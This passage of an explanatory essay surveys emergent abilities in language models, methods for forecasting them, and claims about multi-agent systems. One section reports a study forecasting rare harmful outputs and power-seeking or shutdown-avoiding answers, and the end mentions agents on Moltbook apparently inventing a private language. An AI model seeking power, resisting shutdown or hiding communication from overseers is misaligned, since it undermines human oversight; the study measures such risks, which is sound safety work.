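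Suppose that small, medium and large models learn a skill in 20%, 50% and 80% of training runs. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success. That jump is equally likely to fall between small and medium or between medium and large. The graph would seem to show a threshold, even though the chance of success rose in equal steps.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layers to random values, and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller model scored near 0% in some runs and 25% or more in others, while the larger one consistently scored around 25% or more. Random guessing scores 25%, so a model near 0% was failing to give a valid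 answer. Much of this "emergent" ability was therefore just the ability to answer in multiple-choice format.

Chance also affects when a model learns a skill during training. In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues published *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a study of Pythia, a set of open models whose developers had saved 154 snapshots of each training run. The study covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

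The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. Because this probability is a continuous measure, the scoring method did not cause the jump. At the same time, some attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and concentrated it on a few useful tokens. The word "sparse" in the paper's title refers to this concentration. In the number task, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy.

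To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the snapshot just after the jump into the one just before it, and left the rest of the earlier model alone. Copying the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. The team found similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

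They also built artificial tasks in which they knew which inputs the model needed to attend to. In one, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells in a row, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the right cells, learning began after about 100 steps. The hard part was therefore finding the right cells, and larger models may find them sooner because they have more attention heads.

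This is good evidence that some jumps are real, but only for simple skills in small models. The Pythia models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities develop in the same way. They also measured each jump on a single prompt. The jump came at different times for different prompts on the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Averaging may also explain how overall loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly, since the loss averages over a huge number of skills.

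### Emergence as a change inside the model

Some researchers object to calling a jump in scores "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take the word from the study of complex systems, where it means a new organisation that allows a simpler description of the system. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without tracking each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues want to use the term for language models only when success at a task comes with a comparable change inside the network, such as a compact internal representation that the model uses to solve problems.

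On this view, a sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may fail until a programmer adds a missing loop and then work, but nobody would call its success emergent. Claims of emergence in language models need particular care because the models learn from a vast amount of human writing that already contains facts, rules and worked solutions. A new ability may only mean that the model has absorbed more of them.

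Krakauer and colleagues' example of a promising case is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The model had not grown in size and its scores had not jumped, so this would not count as emergence under Wei and colleagues' definition. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

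*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, likewise calls for experiments that alter a model's internal workings before calling an ability "mechanistically emergent". The Pythia study did such an experiment, but it is less clear whether its 16 heads amount to the simple description that Krakauer and colleagues want.

The stricter definition is probably too strict for forecasting. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability needs to know whether it could arrive without warning, whatever happens inside the model. Outsiders also usually can't inspect the most capable models. But internal evidence can help predict how far an ability will extend. For example, a model should manage sums it has never seen if it has learned a general method of addition, but won't if it has only memorised examples.

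### Checking a reported jump

A reader can check most reported jumps without running a model. For example, Krakauer and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-3 models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. The jump from 8% to 80% looks dramatic.

The first check is to try another metric. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of about 1%, 8% and 80% for the whole answer correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The conversion is rough, but it turns the tenfold leap from 8% to 80% into an approximate doubling. The best check uses a measure such as the probability of the right answer and compares it with what guessing would score.

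The next step is to check the gaps between model sizes. Going from 6 billion to 13 billion parameters is about one doubling, and it raised accuracy per digit by 21 percentage points. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion is nearly four doublings, and it raised accuracy by 50 points, or about 13 per doubling. Progress per doubling was no faster after 13 billion parameters than before. The final leap looks large partly because OpenAI had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Results from intermediate sizes would show whether the rise was gradual.

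Retraining the models with more random seeds would show whether one of them did well by chance. Even ten runs would give only a rough answer. If three succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Repeated runs of the largest models are too expensive, but results from other model families can partly substitute for them. LaMDA's arithmetic performance also jumped, though at 68 billion parameters rather than the 13 billion of OpenAI's model. A lucky run at OpenAI is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but neither size is a general threshold.

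The remaining check is whether the training data included the task or something very like it. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles well-known tests, which is legitimate but makes comparisons misleading. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) adjusted for this by giving every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it. Most of the reported jumps they examined then largely vanished, including some that the choice of metric could not explain. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale after the adjustment. The smaller models had apparently lacked practice at the task more than the capacity to learn it. If a developer doesn't disclose its training data, the best substitute is to test the model on questions that were written after its training ended and that differ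 in form from the published ones.

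## How to predict an ability before a model has it

Du and colleagues could find the loss at which exam performance began to rise sharply only after some of their models had passed it. A developer or regulator needs the forecast earlier, preferably before anyone has paid to train the larger model. Most of the methods researchers have tried measure something in small models, fit a curve and extend it to larger ones. The methods differ in what they measure and in whether the small models must already show some sign of the ability.

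### From training loss to test score

A model's loss falls much more regularly with scale than its test scores rise. Two-step scaling therefore predicts the large model's loss and then converts that loss into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used it to predict the scores of two open language models, OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their formula for loss is

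L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to small models. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. L measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to the test questions. An S-shaped curve then converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

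Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k is the curve's steepness.

Suppose a team trains three models, each four times as large as the last, and tests them on multiple-choice questions with four options. The training data grows in step with the models, so a formula for the loss needs only one term that shrinks as the models grow.

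| Parameters | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.50 | 26% |
| 400 million | 1.20 | 34% |
| 1.6 billion | 1.02 | 59% |
| 6.4 billion (forecast) | 0.91 | 78% |
| 25.6 billion (forecast) | 0.85 | 87% |

The move to 400 million parameters cut the loss by 0.30, and the move to 1.6 billion cut it by 0.18, or 0.6 times as much. If that ratio holds, the next two moves will cut it by 0.11 and 0.06. The three accuracies fit a curve with b = 25%, a = 75%, k = 10 and L₀ = 1.0, which predicts 87% accuracy at a loss of 0.85. Extrapolating directly from the accuracies would not have worked, because the last move added 25 points and two more gains of that size would bring accuracy to 109%.

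Small errors in the loss can change the forecast a lot. If the loss of the 1.6-billion model had been higher by chance, at 1.04, the ratio would be 0.53 and the predicted loss 0.91. With the same conversion curve, the forecast for the largest model would drop from 87% to 78%.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted their loss formula to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together took less than 1% of the computing power used for the two target models. They fitted the conversion curve to about 1,400 snapshots from those training runs. Across eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter one. On four tests, including MMLU, the forecasts were within 2 points. They were least accurate on two sets of school science questions, where the small models' results also fluctuated more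 between snapshots. Predicting accuracy in one step from model size and data gave average errors of more than 30 points.

The test format made the scores easier to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues counted the option whose text had the highest probability under the model as its answer, because models can't reliably answer with a letter (A, B, C or D) until they have several billion parameters. Scores in this format already rose gradually in small models. They also compared several versions of the method on the two target models, so the reported error of the version they recommend is probably slightly lower than it would be on new models.

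### Why the conversion to a score often fails

Other researchers have had less success predicting performance from scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to predict, or showed no trend.

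Ordinary choices by the experimenter could also change the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When models from the two groups had the same loss on C4, they did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they had the same loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 looked much better. On another test, switching the loss measure from C4 to code reversed which collection seemed better. Three of the ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies showed a different trend in each.

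Lourie, Hu and Cho's 39% figure counts only tasks whose score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so it is not a success rate for every method. They classed S-shaped curves like Bhagia and colleagues' as irregular, since such curves are hard to extend from the flat part alone.

Multiple-choice scoring partly explains why abilities are hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the correlation between this number and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90%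 of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, that share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they counted only whether the model's top choice was right.

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the small one did, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore has to predict the wrong answers' probabilities too. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on those probabilities. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that took wrong answers into account, but their prediction errors grew on several tests, including MMLU.

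Poorly tuned small models are another source of error. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. The result depended mostly on hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how much the model changes at each step. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings.

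That work improves the forecast of loss, but small errors still compound when a forecaster extends the curve, and converting loss to a score remains a separate problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. The link between loss and ability is weaker when the data differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost identical loss can differ substantially in task performance.

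### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts by an AI company appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, and the prediction was very close. OpenAI made it by fitting the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

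OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, from models with at most one thousandth of its compute. It registered these predictions before training ended. The formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that for one problem, ten times the compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. A model that solves the problem in 1% of attempts would then be followed by models that solve it in 10%, 32% and 56%. The first increase is tenfold and the last less than twofold, but on the logarithmic scale each is the same halving.

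OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Its published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The method cannot use a pass rate of zero, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. It was forecasting how quickly rare successes would become common, not whether an ability that small models never showed would appear.

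Extending a trend can give the wrong forecast, as it did for Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. Paying $10 for a 90% chance of winning $100 is a good bet even if it loses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the worked examples the model sees first, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model can therefore wrongly learn to check whether the person won. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse on this task than smaller ones. GPT-4's accuracy rose sharply, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

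### Fine-tuning small models to bring an ability forward

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend in success rates to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave such models extra training on the task, known as fine-tuning. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and training on more examples made it appear in still weaker ones. By measuring this shift for different numbers of examples, they could estimate how capable a model would need to be to do the task with only the few examples in its prompt.

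They described performance as flat at first and then rising in a straight line as loss falls:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, L is the model's loss on general text, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. A second formula gives E from the number of fine-tuning examples, D: E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast.

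Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to snapshots of an open model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion from the same family. The four tests were MMLU, school maths problems, common-sense questions and judgements of whether sentences are grammatical. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in units of loss. To test how far ahead the method could predict, they removed the most advanced snapshots and fitted the formulas again. The method could predict abilities that appeared at up to 4.3 times the compute of the remaining snapshots on MMLU and 3.9 times on the maths problems, but only 1.9 times on the common-sense questions and 2.3 times on the grammar test.

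Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has checked. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Testing this would take a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same mix of data. The predicted threshold was a loss only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1 in the loss would greatly change the predicted model size.

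Fine-tuning may also be less informative about work that combines many skills. A few hundred examples can show a model how to do school maths, but Snell and colleagues warn that a similar number may not show an agent how to do a task that requires it to plan, write code and recover from mistakes.

### Predicting one score from others

Outsiders usually can't train a series of models, but they can test the ones that companies release. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. Three summary numbers for each model captured about 97% of the variation in the scores. One of them, roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80%. The other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

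If S stands for a model's summary numbers and E for its error rate on a new task, the method uses two relations:

logit(E) = β·S + α

S = θ·log(C) + ν

The logit turns a share between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, so a straight line in S becomes an S-shaped curve in E. The constants β and α vary by task but are the same for every model. The values of θ and ν vary by model family, because some developers get more ability than others from the same training compute C.

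Ruan and colleagues fitted the task relation to models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, then tested it on stronger models. The relation predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the arithmetic tasks, they used a lower cutoff because too many models below the original cutoff already had near-perfect scores.

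The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against future models. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than a test on old models, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the results.

They also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. This test had very few data points, because they held back only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

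The prediction for GPT-4 also used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. The method can thus help someone with a finished model avoid a difficult evaluation, but to predict what an untrained model will do, a forecaster must also know how efficiently the developer turns compute into ability. Training after the main run can change that efficiency. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute vary widely in performance for this reason. It estimates the highest performance that a given amount of compute is likely to allow, rather than a single expected score.

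### Forecasting rare behaviour from many samples

Some abilities matter even if a model shows them once in a million conversations. A company might test a model on a thousand requests for dangerous information, see it refuse them all, and then release it to users who send billions of requests. The Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict a model's behavior on the larger set of requests from its behavior on the smaller one.

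For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would give the unwanted response, even if it had refused when tested. They looked at the ten highest-risk requests in the test set. The negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of requests. This is the same form as OpenAI's formula for coding, with requests in place of compute. If the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1% chance of producing the unwanted response and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10% chance, the formula gives 32% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 56% for the riskiest of 100,000.

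Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests was too low in 72%. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

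Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and asked whether any would make it choose power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do in a real job.

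All these tests assumed that later requests would resemble earlier ones, but real attackers adapt when their requests fail. Small samples are also a problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports forecasts for eleven open models, each based on 44 prompts. Every model's forecast was too low for some number of later prompts, and the largest underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246 across models. Larger models were not consistently easier to predict.

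### Watching for a precursor during training

A developer can also look inside a model while it trains. For example, language models learn to continue repeated patterns. In Baherwani and colleagues' number task, one attention head, called a previous-token head, attended to the previous token, and another, called an induction head, attended to the token to copy. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that the previous-token head forms first, which makes it a possible warning sign of the ability.

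Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small two-layer transformers, the standard type of language model, on an artificial language. The models differed only in their random seeds. Howe recorded when a previous-token head, a component that attends to the token before the current one, passed a set strength and when the model became able to copy repeated patterns. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order across models. The head passed the set strength a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point.

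A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

The models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so anyone who had seen a few runs could have guessed the time to within about a thousand steps without the precursor. Howe used the precursor and half of the runs to set a much narrower forecast window of 300 steps, and the ability appeared within it in all 15 of the other runs.

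Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on new runs. It was right in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. It also gave no false alarms in six runs that he had set up so that the ability could not develop.

Further tests exposed two weaknesses. In a language where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons, the head formed even in models that could never learn to copy, so the rule gave false alarms in all 10 such runs. Also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms. Halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability, so a fixed 975 steps would have been wrong. Howe found that the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, and a range based on this ratio was correct in all five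 new runs.

The precursor also comes before the ability in public models. An early snapshot of OLMo 2 had the precursor but not the ability, and the next one Howe examined had the ability. But this is one simple ability, and researchers had known its precursor for years. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that would worry a regulator. Howe's advance predictions are also recorded only in his own public repository, with no outside body to vouch for them.

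### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now put a large part of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. A forecast from the main training run can miss what this stage adds. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) presents a study that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPUs) to look for a scaling law. The resulting formula, as given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a regularly updated survey, is

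r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute that yields half the total gain, and B controls how steeply performance rises. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted performance over the remaining 50,000.

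The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run. Suppose two models both start at 20%, but the first has a ceiling of 60% and the second has a ceiling of 90%. With suitable values of C_mid, both can reach 24% after one unit of compute and 27% after two, and still be only about a point apart after four. After 100 units, the first is at 56% and the second is at 79%.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem and forecast only the early, rising part of the curve. They used chess, where a computer can check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss after training on the games predicted its success on the puzzles at a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved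 faster. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, so the loss formula may still be useful for models that are later trained with reinforcement learning.

Predictions for one subject may not carry over to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. How well early results predicted later ones also depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

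Cheng and colleagues also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning often raised success on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. In those cases, giving the original model many attempts showed what training could make reliable. It showed only part of this on a planning task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts and the model trained on mathematics solved 51%.

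### How far ahead each method has worked

| Method | Models | Furthest successful forecast | Fixed before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step scaling | From 1.3 billion parameters to 13 billion | About 200 times the compute of the largest small model | No |
| OpenAI's loss forecast | GPT-4, size undisclosed | 10,000 times the compute | Yes, soon after training began |
| OpenAI's coding forecast | GPT-4, size undisclosed | 1,000 times the compute | Yes, before training ended |
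| Fine-tuning | From 3 billion parameters to 7 billion and 13 billion | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute, depending on the task | No |
| Observational scaling | Up to 405 billion parameters | Models released up to four months later, given their other scores | Yes, for 20 models |
| Rare behaviour | Claude models, sizes undisclosed | Up to about 1,000 times as many requests to the same model | No, but tested on separate requests |
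| Internal precursor | Two-layer transformers | About 15% of the time to the ability | Yes, in three sets of new runs |

OpenAI's forecasts extrapolated furthest, but they concerned loss, which falls smoothly, and problems that small models could sometimes solve. When the small models scored at chance, the furthest successful forecast extended to 4.3 times the compute. A company that correctly predicts its next model's coding score may therefore still be unable to predict whether the model will gain an ability that no current model shows.

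In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models, and hoped that other developers would do the same. If companies published these predictions before training, with a probability for each, outsiders could score them by the same rules as any other forecasts.

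## How to judge claims about abilities that arise in groups of AI agents

A developer that correctly predicts its next model's scores may still be surprised by what a thousand copies of the model do together. Developers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. They often connect several agents in a multi-agent system, where the agents exchange messages or divide the work.

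The most ambitious claim about such systems is that general intelligence will first appear in one of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. It argues that a network of agents might meet this definition before any single agent does, because agents would pass tasks they couldn't do to agents that could. It calls this patchwork AGI. Its main argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies will build many cheaper specialists and connect them.

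In one example, a group of agents writes a report on a company's finances. One agent plans the work, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs code to analyse trends. The group can do something that no member can, but only because each member has different tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code might write the same report.

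Tomašev and colleagues accept that there might be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems beyond any of their members, in enough subjects to count as general. They would still use the term, in a weaker sense, for a network that included people if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs. Anyone forecasting patchwork AGI would therefore have to specify which agents count as one system and how much people may contribute.

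### Why a group might do better than one agent

A group of agents sometimes does better than a single agent only because it uses more computing. If an agent solves a problem in 20% of attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed (1 − 0.8¹⁰). As long as there is a way to recognise the right answer, ten agents that never communicate can achieve this, and so can one agent that tries ten times.

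A group can also benefit from division of labour, because agents can work at the same time and each needs to keep only part of the material in its limited working memory. This benefit can often be predicted from how well individual agents do each part of the job. For example, if a job has three independent parts and the agents do each one correctly 90% of the time, the whole job will be right about 73% of the time.

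The claim that something new has emerged is strongest when a behaviour exists only because the agents respond to one another. In a classic 2019 OpenAI experiment, simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and were rewarded only for hiding or finding. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers also found a way to ride on top of boxes, which the researchers had not known was possible. Competition produced these skills during training, but a trained seeker could then use a ramp by itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can learn new skills by competing than that a group has abilities its members lack.

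### Where teams helped and where they hurt

Many comparisons give a team more computing than the single agent it is supposed to beat. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google, tried to match the computing, tools and instructions. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together.
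- In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a central agent, but the others can also exchange messages directly.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, with 260 combinations in all. These are the average success rates:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
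|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing company finances (Finance Agent) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Searching the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
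| Making items in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Averaged across all benchmarks, using a team changed performance by close to zero. Teams did well on financial analysis because agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately and then combine their findings. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although only the agent making the item was needed. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each combination faced only 20 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

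Kim and colleagues may also not have matched computing exactly between teams and single agents. They report that centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so the teams must have used more tokens. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore have come from extra computing.

The researchers also fitted a formula to predict how well each arrangement would do. On combinations left out of the fitting, it picked the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based on the model's ability alone. It predicted the scores themselves much less well, explaining about 37% of the variation. A far simpler formula using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success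 rates on an entirely new kind of task remain difficult to predict.

The study's best-supported finding is that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, although debate between agents slightly raised an already high score on Workbench. If the rule also holds for newer models, teams will stop helping on more of today's tasks as single agents improve. But the strongest models in the study were from 2025 and the largest teams had nine agents, so the results may not apply to newer models or to networks of thousands of agents.

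Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, also found that teams often gained little over single agents. Six experts examined records from seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some came from poor design, such as unclear roles, and some from inadequate checking of the results. Others came from agents ignoring or misunderstanding one another, which cannot happen when an agent works alone.

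*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction-market questions. On one question, criticism from other agents suppressed a minority view that was correct. On another, agents working in sequence failed to check weak evidence, and the team still gave a confident probability. These are single cases, so they show how a team can go wrong but not how often.

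*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different owners and hold private information. In one type of failure it describes, an agent has a useful ability that the other agents never discover. This is a particular problem for patchwork AGI, which depends on agents finding others with the skills they lack.

### A test for coordination

Success rates alone can't show whether agents are coordinating. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for coordination directly with a guessing game. Ten agents each chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not exchange messages or see one another's guesses, and did not know how many others were playing. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back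 and forth past the target, so they needed to react differently from one another.

One of Riedl's measures was

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

where V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess, and I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. S is positive if the state of the whole group predicts its future better than the members' separate guesses do when their information is added up.

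Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, V is 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match, and V stays the same in the next round. Knowing V now gives one bit of information about V in the next round, while knowing either agent's choice alone gives none, so S is 1.

Riedl then compared the real games with shuffled data. One shuffle mixed guesses between agents, which removed any lasting roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved its own habits but broke their connection with the other agents' guesses at the same moment.

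The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had an invented personality. In the third, agents had the rules, personalities and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The pooled results showed signs of coordination in all three conditions. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance test on the measure above, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from combining many groups.

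The instruction to think about others had the clearest effect. Agents took on more stable roles, and their joint behaviour predicted the group's next error better. But these groups did not win significantly more often. In earlier trials, each additional member had cut the odds of winning by about 8%, and a single agent could win easily by halving the range after each answer. Riedl does not claim that teams beat a single agent. The experiment is evidence of behaviour that exists only in a group, but that behaviour gave the group no ability that a single agent lacks.

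*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests of this kind before attributing a team's success to emergence. Riedl cautions that such measures are hard to estimate from short records, and this study used only one game.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within three days it had more than 150,000 registered agents. They seemed to debate whether they were conscious, start a religion called Crustafarianism, declare humanity obsolete and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the beginning of runaway AI progress.

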